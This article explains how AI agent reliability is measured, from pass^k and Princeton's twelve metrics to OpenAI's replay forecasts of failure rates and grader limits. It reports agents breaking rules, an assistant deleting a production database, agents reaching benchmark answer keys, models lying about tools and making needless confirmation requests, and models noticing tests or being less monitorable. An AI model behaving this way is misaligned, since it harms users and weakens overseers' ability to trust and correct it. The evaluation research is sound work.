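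In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can do only one, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if its messages contain both amounts and the database ends up in the one correct state, with only the water bottle returned. A program checks this, so nobody has to judge the conversation, and the wording can differ from run to run. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could still pass if it broke a rule by processing the return without asking the customer to confirm it.

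Programmers already used a metric called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits coding, where automatic tests can pick out a working attempt. A customer who asks for a refund needs the only attempt to work, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If testers run each task n times and c of those runs succeed, the estimate is

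pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With four successes in five runs and k = 2, it is 6/10, or 0.60. Squaring the observed success rate would give 0.64, and that shortcut overestimates pass^k on average.

OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61 percent of the retail tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8, the average chance of completing a task in all eight of eight attempts, was only about 25 percent. Pass^8 would have been 2 percent if every task had the same 61 percent chance of success, and 61 percent if each task either always succeeded or always failed. GPT-4o could therefore probably do some tasks almost every time and many others only some of the time.

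### Two agents with the same average

Two agents can both have an average success rate of 90 percent but differ in pass^8. Suppose the first has a 90 percent chance of success on each run of every task. Its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 43 percent. The second always completes nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth, so its pass^8 is 90 percent.

If an agent always fails when a customer has paid with two vouchers, the company can send those customers to staff and let the agent handle the rest. No such rule works for an agent that fails unpredictably in one conversation out of ten, so staff would have to check every conversation. Letting the agent try again would help only if something could detect the failed attempt, preferably before any money was paid out.

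A company can manage the predictable agent's failures only after it has found the task that the agent fails. Until then, the agent fails the same customers every time, like the assistant that got every question in Welsh wrong. The company also has to recognise requests for that task when they arrive, because real customers don't label their requests by task.

Testers learn little about any one task by running it only a few times. The erratic agent passes a given task five times in a row 59 percent of the time, and an agent that passes all five runs could still have a failure rate as high as 45 percent on that task. Twenty passes out of twenty lower that bound to 14 percent. But a few runs per task are enough to reveal the pattern across many tasks. If testers run 100 tasks five times each, the erratic agent should produce mixed results on about 41 of them and the predictable agent on none.

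Real agents also differ in how consistently they succeed. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test on programming tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in 26.6 percent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 23.4 percent. Opus succeeded at least once on 47 tasks and Astra on 36, but Astra succeeded in all five runs on 15 tasks and Opus on nine. A company that can check several attempts and keep the best might therefore prefer Opus, while one that must use the first attempt might prefer Astra.

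### Twelve metrics

In the Princeton University study *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured much more than repeated success. They use "reliability" more broadly than the standard engineering definition, which requires a clear notion of failure, an operational profile and known operating conditions. They argue that general-purpose agents have none of these yet. An administrator with one refund agent and a known group of customers can define all three, and so can use both the standard definition and the broader one.

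The researchers took four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields. Consistency means the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness means it copes with changed conditions, predictability means its confidence indicates when it will fail, and safety means its failures do limited harm. The table shows the twelve metrics, with the lowest and highest scores among 15 agents on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

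| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Action mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action | 0.77–0.90 |
| Consistency | Action order | Whether runs take actions in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | How steady cost and effort are | 0.68–0.81 |
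| Robustness | Faults | Success kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Environment | Success kept when data formats and tool interfaces change | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Prompt | Success kept when the request is reworded | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures | 0.54–0.75 |
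| Predictability | Brier score | How close stated confidence is to each outcome | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are | 0.39–0.88 |

Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. With five runs per task, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. The preprint used a faulty formula that gave every mixed result a zero, so the 30 to 75 percent range in the team's early publicity isn't comparable with the corrected scores.

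Robustness is an agent's success rate under changed conditions divided by its success rate under the original ones. If the agent completes 80 percent of the original tasks and 68 percent of the reworded ones, its prompt robustness is 0.68/0.80 = 0.85. The researchers cap the ratio at 1, so an agent that does better under the changed conditions doesn't score higher than one that does equally well under both.

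For predictability, each agent finishes a task and then rates its confidence from 0 to 100. Suppose two agents each succeed on 70 percent of tasks. One reports 70 percent confidence every time, which is perfect calibration but gives no hint about which tasks failed. The other reports 95 percent after its successes and 30 percent after its failures, so a company could send its low-confidence cases to staff. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier metric combines both qualities:

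Brier metric = 1 − average of (c − y)²,

where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The agent that always reports 70 percent gets 0.79, and the more informative one gets 0.97.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier metric. The researchers leave out safety because an average can hide rare disasters, and they recommend setting a separate hard limit against any decline in safety. Their separate safety score equals one minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity of violations, so an agent that does the worst possible harm in 1 percent of tasks still scores 0.99. An administrator therefore also needs to know the number of severe violations.

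### What the Princeton team found

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers tested them on 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times and also tried five rewordings of each request. In separate runs, they injected faults into tool calls with a probability of 0.2, or changed data formats and tool parameter names.

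Accuracy varied much more than reliability. The four most accurate agents on the leaderboard completed 78 percent of tasks on average, and the four least accurate completed 29 percent, but their overall reliability scores averaged 0.86 and 0.73. Over the 24 months of releases, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

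Consistency remained weak. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but took them in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Costs also varied between runs of the same task, especially on GAIA.

Most agents handled tool faults and changed formats well, but rewording a request hurt their performance more. The paraphrases kept the meaning but imitated ordinary typing, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments. The most sensitive agent on the leaderboard lost 24 percent of its original success rate. Rabanser and colleagues found larger losses on GAIA than on τ-bench, where an agent that misreads a request has fewer different actions it could take.

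Calibration improved noticeably in newer models, most in Anthropic's. Discrimination improved somewhat on τ-bench but stagnated or got worse on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gave confidence ratings that were better than random selection for deciding which cases to accept, and only modestly. A company could therefore learn roughly how often its agent fails and still not know which conversations to check.

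Recent models broke fewer rules, and most violations were low or moderate in severity. In the customer-service tasks, every model's most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

### How much the scores can support

Some of the gap between accuracy and reliability comes from the choice of metrics. An agent that fails every task gets a perfect score for outcome consistency, so a weak model can start with a high score and have little room to improve. The least accurate agent on Princeton's leaderboard completes 16.7 percent of tasks and scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, while one that completes 50.3 percent scores 0.55. Repeated failure is easier to diagnose, but it doesn't help the customer. An administrator should read outcome consistency alongside accuracy, or use pass^k, which gives no credit for repeated failure.

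The Brier metric has the opposite problem, because it can rise with accuracy even when an agent gets no better at spotting its own failures. An agent that always reports its average success rate gets 0.75 at 50 percent accuracy and 0.84 at 80 percent. This metric accounts for about three quarters of the difference in overall reliability between the four most accurate and four least accurate agents, so the other two components have improved even less than the overall score suggests.

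The fault test looks mild. In the published pseudocode, the test software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30, 50 and 70 percent, so an error reaches the agent in only about 2 percent of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). In a task with ten calls, the agent has about an 81 percent chance of encountering no faults. The high scores are therefore not evidence that agents handle serious outages well.

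The researchers acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and that they tested only one scaffold on each. A scaffold is the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its steps. A different scaffold could change the results. The researchers also reduced randomness in the models' output where they could, which may make the agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. The τ-bench results come from only 26 tasks, so each task accounts for nearly 4 percentage points of accuracy.

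GPT-4o judged the safety violations, and the team has not yet validated its safety metrics against human judgement. If GPT-4o misses subtle violations, the compliance scores are too high. The researchers also argue that their metrics could have exposed some well-known failures in advance, such as when Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. This is plausible, but they matched the metrics to the incidents afterwards and did not test the agents involved.

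Benchmark errors can also distort the results. An earlier audit had found mistakes, including wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers kept only the other 26. Accuracy and calibration improved on those tasks because the grader no longer marked confident, correct agents as wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, possibly because a competent agent fails every time when the answer key is wrong, which counts as perfect consistency.

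The team also found three ways for agents to reach GAIA's answers. The answers were in a file that agents could open, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and some agents went straight to copies of the answers online. The team fixed the first two problems and blocked common websites that host the answers. A company that builds its own tests should make the same checks, because an agent that finds the answers can pass repeatedly and look reliable.

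### Would better models solve the problem?

Rabanser and colleagues argue for measuring reliability separately because two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. They accept that a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent and can honestly report complete confidence, but they note that current agents are far from perfect.

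The objection has some force, because an agent has less room to be inconsistent as its accuracy rises. For an average success rate a, pass^8 must lie between a^8 and a. That range is 43 to 90 percent when a is 90 percent, 92 to 99 percent when a is 99 percent, and 99.2 to 99.9 percent when a is 99.9 percent. But a company with a million requests a day would still have 10,000 failures a day at 99 percent accuracy, and it would matter a great deal whether staff could tell where to look for them.

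In *New Paper*, an essay on the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that high-stakes autonomous use needs 99.9 to 99.999 percent accuracy before unpredictable failures stop mattering. They doubt that language-model agents are on track to reach that level. They acknowledge that reliability, though improving more slowly than accuracy, may not be improving slowly in absolute terms, since extending the current linear trend would bring perfect reliability in about three years. They reject that forecast because they expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be about as hard as the one before. This expectation is reasonable, but their tests do not establish it.

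In an older study of image recognition, Stanford researchers funded by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, tested more than 500 models on five measures of reliability. Most changes to training improved only one measure at a time. Starting from a model already trained on other data improved performance across the measures, though it slightly reduced accuracy on familiar images. General improvements can therefore make a system more reliable, but only testing can show which aspects have improved.

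### Results from newer models

Several 2026 benchmarks repeat tasks with more recent models. *E-Bench* tests agents on using business software, *OpenGameEval* on programming in a game engine, and *One Success Isn't Reliability* on business workflows that change stored records. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed on a single attempt, at least once, and every time.

| Test and model | Attempts per task | Single attempt | At least once | Every time |
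|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E-Bench*, Kimi-K3 | 3 | 73.8 | 87.6 | 58.8 |
| *OpenGameEval*, Claude Fable 5 | 5 | 65.5 | 80.4 | 48.8 |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 32.1 | 56.2 | 15.5 |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5 | 79.1 | 47.5 |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability*, GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 58.3 | 71.0 | 46.9 |

Agents still complete many more tasks occasionally than they complete reliably, but their consistency on the business workflows has improved. Out of 507 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 215, Claude Opus 5 for 160 and GPT-6 Astra for 129. Higher accuracy alone probably doesn't explain the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, because their single-attempt success rates, 32 and 66.5 percent, are about equally far from 50 percent, where mixed results can be most common. Consistency improved more on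 these workflows than the Princeton team found on GAIA, although the tasks are different.

*SEATauBench* (2026), a version of τ-bench for Southeast Asian languages, measures robustness by dividing pass^k by the single-attempt success rate. On the business workflows, this ratio is about 0.71 for Opus 5 and 0.80 for Astra, so Astra's success rate falls proportionally less when every attempt must succeed. Instability depends on the agent as well as the task. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), the share of tasks whose results varied between runs ranged from 18 to 46 percent across agents on the same 50 tasks.

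Agents can be just as inconsistent in how safely they behave. *BARC-Bench* (2026) gives agents ordinary requests that could have harmful consequences and counts a task as safe only if none of five attempts breaks a rule. GPT-6 Astra was safe on 72.7 percent of the 110 tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 on 37.3 percent. These figures don't estimate how often the agents would cause harm in normal use, because the benchmark deliberately uses risky requests.

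Benchmark builders also tend to choose tasks that are difficult for current models, since easy ones don't show which models are better. Hard tasks are likely to produce more mixed results than routine customer requests. A company that wants to know how its agent will behave needs its own test tasks, which might include replayed real traffic.

### How companies use unreliable agents

Many companies deploy agents anyway and manage the risk by limiting what the agents can do. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 development teams and collected survey answers about 86 systems in production or pilot use (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2026). Among the 60 systems with data on how many steps the agent took before a person intervened, 68 percent took at most ten and 47 percent took fewer than five.

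Short runs leave less time for mistakes to accumulate. If each step independently has a 99 percent chance of being right, an agent gets all ten steps of a ten-step run right about 90 percent of the time, and all fifty steps of a fifty-step run right about 61 percent of the time. Some agents can recover from a mistake, so they succeed more often than these figures suggest. But agents can also base later steps on a mistake, and Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, warn that a wrong decision at step 7 may not become visible until step 50.

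Interviewed teams also restrict their agents' access. One agent investigates software incidents in read-only mode and writes reports for engineers, who decide what to change. Other teams let an agent write only in a sandbox, an isolated copy where checks run before anything reaches the live system. Some give agents the same access rights as the employees who use them. Many start with internal users, because mistakes do less harm there and experts are nearby. In 16 of the 20 cases, the agent follows a workflow that people laid out in advance.

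Human checking was the most common evaluation method, used for 74 percent of the 31 systems for which the question was answered. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark set and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. This can be reasonable, because some tasks have no quick test of success. A team whose agent handles insurance approvals, for example, may learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval is delayed or the organisation loses money.

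Teams that use an AI grader combine it with human review. In some cases the grader sends low-confidence answers to experts, who also check a random sample of the high-confidence ones. As the Princeton results show, the random sample matters because confidence may not separate good answers from bad, in which case many failures will be among the high-confidence answers that nobody would otherwise check.

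Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks, and companies could decline to take part, so the percentages describe their sample rather than all deployed agents. Today's models may also allow looser limits. Because the study covers agents that reached a pilot or production, it can't show whether failed projects used the same precautions. It is good evidence of how teams make deployment possible, but weaker evidence that their methods are sufficient.

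### From pilot to unattended use

Rabanser and colleagues recommend minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its pilot, with stricter requirements when nobody reviews its work, but they don't set the numbers. According to Huo and colleagues, there is no widely accepted standard for when an agent has had enough testing. Under their checklist, a company records every step the agent takes, identifies the likely failures in its field, sets acceptance criteria over repeated runs, and tests the whole workflow in a copy of the live environment. It also decides which actions need approval beforehand, which need review afterwards, and how to roll back. These precautions are sensible, but they can't make deployment "risk-free", as Huo and colleagues promise in their title.

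The thresholds must depend on the consequences of failure. Suppose the refund agent will handle 10,000 refunds a day. The company can correct 100 ordinary mistakes a day but will accept at most one serious mistake, such as paying the wrong person. It could require the following at 95 percent confidence.

| Question | Threshold for unattended refunds |
|---|---|
| Are ordinary mistakes below 1%? | No failures in 300 new tasks, or at most 20 in 3,000 |
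| Are serious mistakes below 0.01%? | None in 30,000 refunds |
| Does wording matter? | The same 1% limit on a separate set of reworded requests |
| Does confidence identify failures? | The same 1% limit among the cases the agent would handle alone |

A good agent is more likely to pass with the larger sample. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent would complete 300 tasks without a failure only 22 percent of the time, but would have at most 20 failures in 3,000 tasks about 92 percent of the time. Repeated runs of the same task don't count towards these samples. They are used to find the types of request where results vary, so that staff can keep handling those requests.

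The agent may pass only for some types of request, such as returns of a single undamaged item. The company can release the agent for those types and hold it back from the rest, but it should test the chosen types again on new tasks because some may have passed by luck.

A pilot in which staff approve every refund can supply the 30,000 cases. Staff need to examine each case properly, because they may stop looking closely after approving hundreds of correct refunds. A canary release can follow, in which ordinary software outside the model enforces a fixed limit on each refund. Huo and colleagues also suggest letting agents learn from past runs, but each lesson that changes the agent's behaviour also changes the served system, which then needs new tests.

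The company has to decide, separately from the calculations, whether 100 ordinary mistakes a day are acceptable, whether a refund delayed by a week counts as ordinary or serious, and how similar two requests must be to count as the same type. It should make these choices before it sees the results, when it has less reason to adjust them to suit the agent. It also has to compare the agent with the staff who now issue the refunds, whose error rate it may never have measured.

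## OpenAI's forecasts of failure rates from replayed conversations

OpenAI forecasts how often a new model will fail by having it respond to conversations that users have already had. A company could test a refund agent the same way, instead of making up requests and guessing what its customers will ask. OpenAI described the method, which it calls deployment simulation, in June 2026 and now publishes some of its forecasts when it releases a model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares such forecasts with how ChatGPT models later behaved. The researchers work at OpenAI, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison because the conversations are private.

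### From old conversations to a forecast

The researchers randomly sample user messages from recent conversations with the model now in service. They keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and delete the old model's reply and everything after it. The unreleased candidate model then writes its own reply, which no user sees. A replay can use conversations that ended weeks ago, whereas a shadow run has to keep pace with the live service. Replay shares the shadow run's weakness in long conversations, though Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts.

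An automated audit next searches the new replies for unrecorded kinds of failure. The researchers add any important ones to their list of known failures, write a grader for each (a set of instructions for another language model), and then freeze the graders. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast rate for that failure. After release, the researchers run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

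Freezing the graders ensures that a difference between forecast and outcome doesn't come from a change in their instructions. But if a grader never detects some form of a failure, that form is missing from both the forecast and the observed rate, so the forecast can still look accurate. False alarms are also a problem when failures are rare. A grader that wrongly flags one good reply in 10,000 adds 10 flags per 100,000, enough to double the apparent rate of a failure that occurs 10 times per 100,000.

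OpenAI gives its rates per 100,000 turns, where a turn is one reply from the assistant. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, gives a forecast of about 8.6 harassment policy violations per 100,000 turns. At that rate, an assistant that sends a million replies a day would produce about 86 violations daily. The forecast covers the model's own output, so filters outside the model may stop some of these replies from reaching users.

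### The study

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The researchers used GPT-5 Thinking to grade the replies for 20 categories of failure. Eleven concern content or advice that OpenAI prohibits, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task.

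The sample excludes business accounts, software that calls the models directly, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The results may not hold for that traffic.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team did some of the work on this second set after the release.

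### Forecasts against outcomes

Replay did best at forecasting whether a failure would become more or less common. OpenAI's existing tool for this is Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Across the three model changes, the researchers could compare the two methods in 13 cases where the rate of a category of prohibited content changed by at least 1.5 times. Replay got the direction right in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in 7. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports these results as 92 and 54 percent, which makes the sample seem larger than it is.

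Only four of the 13 cases involve GPT-5.4. Replay got all four right and Challenging Prompts got two. Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where no model failed any of the prompts, so the test showed no change. Excluding the extremism cases, replay got nine out of ten right and Challenging Prompts got seven. This still favours replay, but ten cases are too few to establish much.

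The forecasts did less well at predicting the size of the failure rates. The table shows seven of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 turns. Its last column assumes a million replies a day.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Observed failures a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 3,223 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 2,068 |
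| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1,102 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 634 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 352 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 176 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 46 |

Replay predicted GPT-5.4's failure rates no better than assuming they would be the same as GPT-5.2's. The researchers compared the two forecasts using a preregistered score, which is better when a forecast makes the observed number of failures more probable. Replay scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The p-value was 0.66, so if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to replay would occur about two-thirds of the time.

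OpenAI attributes this partly to how similar the two models were. Replay came closer than the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. However, an administrator can't know before release which rates will change that much, and the no-change forecast is bound to be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 wherever they do.

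OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts. For GPT-5.4, assuming no change in failure rates gives about the same median error. Williams and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and observed rates. The correlation is high in large part because some failures are a hundred times as common as others. GPT-5.2's rates correlate with GPT-5.4's almost as well as the replay forecasts do.

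The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the observed rate was 35.2. At a million replies a day, the forecast implied 17 cases, and the observed rate implied 352. Assuming no change in the rate would have given 110, which is also too low but much closer.

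An administrator would look most closely at forecasts of a large change. Six of the GPT-5.4 forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's rate by a factor of about two or more. The rate moved in the forecast direction in four of those categories. In the other two, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, the rate rose although the forecast was for a large fall.

Williams and colleagues also corrected two errors after seeing the outcomes, which changed the results. They had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change assumption look worse than it was. The other error was in the comparison with Challenging Prompts, and fixing it raised the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047. The researchers say that this second result is no longer confirmatory. With the original forecasts from 6 March, the p-value for that comparison is 0.13. The forecasts that OpenAI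 had before release therefore did not clearly beat either alternative.

Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, is the only new kind of failure that OpenAI knows of from this period. The audit finds it in a replay of that model, so OpenAI could have caught it before release. This was an easy test, though, because calculator hacking is fairly common. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kinds of failure. Even if the audit catches every kind that appears at least ten times in the sample, as the researchers assume, it could miss one that occurs almost three times per 100,000 turns, or nearly 30 times a day in a service that sends a million replies daily.

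### Faulty replay or changed traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the replay doesn't reproduce the live service, or because users ask the new model for different things. Williams and colleagues separated these causes after release. They replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and compared the result with its observed failure rates. The model and the conversations were the same, so any gap beyond chance had to come from the replay environment. To isolate the effect of different requests, they compared that replay with the one that used GPT-5.2's conversations, since only the conversations differed.

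The environment caused most of the large errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main fault was in software that generated replies differently from the live service, and they have since fixed it. Traffic still matters, because failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. OpenAI changed its instructions to the models during those weeks, which may explain some of the variation. Even so, the researchers now lean towards using only the most recent conversations.

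Errors in the replay environment affect a comparison between two models less if they distort both models' results in the same way. For harassment, the replays gave rates of 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for the new model, so they predicted almost no change. Comparing 36.5 with GPT-5.2's observed rate of 56 would wrongly suggest a predicted fall of a third. The observed rate rose by 13 percent.

OpenAI compared one replay with another in its forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. It predicted that Sol would produce about as much prohibited content as GPT-5.5, but that sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of turns. OpenAI judged this increase of 200 violations per million turns acceptable. The replay of GPT-5.5 on its own traffic had a median error of only a factor of 1.2, so the environment had probably improved.

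OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, however, because it had changed the replay software too much since making them. The changes also make the published rates hard to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast harassment at 56 per 100,000 turns, over six times the later figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. But when OpenAI tested both models with the same replay software, it found no significant difference in harassment, so most of the apparent improvement is probably due to the change in measurement. An administrator who wants to check a forecast has to keep the old replay software and graders running until the results are available.

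### Whether models notice the test

Some models can tell when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Schoen and Nitishinskaya note in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that this awareness has already influenced the results of some behavioral tests.

Williams and colleagues showed complete conversations to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. The model classified 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones as evaluations. The figure was between 98.9 and 100 percent for traditional evaluations, which included competition mathematics, programming tasks and scenarios that tempt a model to deceive. Most of these were recognizable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named "solution.py". Most of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified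 came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may still not think about being tested while it works. The researchers therefore also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The model explicitly considered that it might be in an alignment test in 0.018 percent of real conversations, 0.007 percent of replays and 27 percent of the deception scenarios. The researchers also looked for metagaming, which is any reasoning about oversight, such as what a grader would like to see, and found it in 0.12 percent of real conversations, 0.08 percent of replays and between 0.8 and 76 percent of traditional evaluations.

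This is strong evidence that replay avoids the obvious signs of a test, at least in chat. But the comparison leaves out Challenging Prompts, which also come from real conversations, so it doesn't show that replay improves on OpenAI's main existing tool in this respect. GPT-5.2 also both wrote and judged the replies, and a more capable model might detect differences that it missed.

### Coding agents and simulated tools

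Agent runs are harder to replay than chats. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one run, reading files, changing code and contacting other services. Those files will have changed by the time of the replay. The researchers also can't connect an unreleased model to the live systems, because it might cause the damage they are trying to forecast.

Instead, another language model writes the responses that the tools would have given. On its own it does this poorly, so Williams and colleagues gave it four aids:

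- the original run, so that an identical call gets the same result, including any temporary outage
- a copy of the code from the time of the original run, in an isolated container where it can execute commands
- a database of tool calls and responses from other conversations
- read-only access to network services

The team used about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees. To test the simulation, they showed GPT-5.4 a real continuation of a run and a simulated one, and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time when the tool simulator had no aids and 49.5 percent of the time when the simulator had all four aids. Random guessing would give 50 percent. When the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own runs, the failure rates were also close to the real ones.

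The result is less conclusive than it looks, because GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools, and the team had tuned the simulator and the judge against each other for eight rounds. The original run is also less useful when the new model diverges widely from it, and new failures seem most likely in those cases.

OpenAI used the method before releasing GPT-5.5, grading the severity of misconduct from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 behaved slightly worse than GPT-5.4 in several categories, but nearly all the misconduct was minor. Both models reached level 3 in 0.01 percent of cases, and neither reached level 4.

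Those figures depend on a grader that may underrate unfamiliar failures. To simulate a new kind of misconduct, OpenAI deleted a known category from the grader's instructions. The grader rated 95 percent of the level 3 cases at level 2 or above, but fewer than half at level 3. OpenAI's staff mainly review levels 3 and 4, so the grader could detect a serious new failure and still rate it too low for staff to review. OpenAI says it is building further checks for unusual cases at lower levels.

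In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. But OpenAI also reported that Astra was less monitorable, meaning that its reasoning reveals less about its behaviour. If the grader relies on that reasoning, Astra may have received fewer flags partly because the grader missed more of its misconduct.

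### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, in place of ChatGPT's logs, which they don't have. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to the release of their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the results with the models' real failure rates.

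Forecasts from replayed WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would fail less often 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They are useful for a rough picture of which failures are common, but are a weak basis for choosing between two models.

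The graders for dishonesty normally read the model's chain of thought, which outsiders usually can't see. Without it, the average error in those categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study of five OpenAI models, found that errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled without the chain of thought. An outsider can check whether an answer is wrong, but will find it much harder to tell from the answer alone that the model had doubts.

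Sheahan and Carroll found that raw errors were about 37 times as large in six categories connected with tools and longer tasks as in the other categories. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used have no more than two user messages, and 3 percent consist only of a greeting. Conversations this short provide little evidence about an agent that works for an hour.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by how often GPT-5.4 judged a reply to be misaligned, using 10,000 WildChat prompts. The ranking almost matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial test conversations, for the 11 models that appear in both. That could mean that ordinary chats provide evidence about high-stakes behaviour, or that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary mistakes, and they don't know which. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's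 models.

Outsiders can therefore learn roughly how common ordinary chat failures are. But only OpenAI could check the WildChat forecasts against real use, and other companies would have to run the same check before anyone could trust such forecasts for their models.

### Forecasting rare failures from the riskiest queries

According to OpenAI, its experiments can't measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A service that sends a million replies a day could have up to five such failures daily, which would be far too many if each one helped somebody make a poison. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic and two academic institutions, present a method for such cases. They get more information from each test query by estimating its elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the harmful behaviour.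 They can ask the same query many times and count the harmful answers, or calculate the chance of one particular answer directly from the model.

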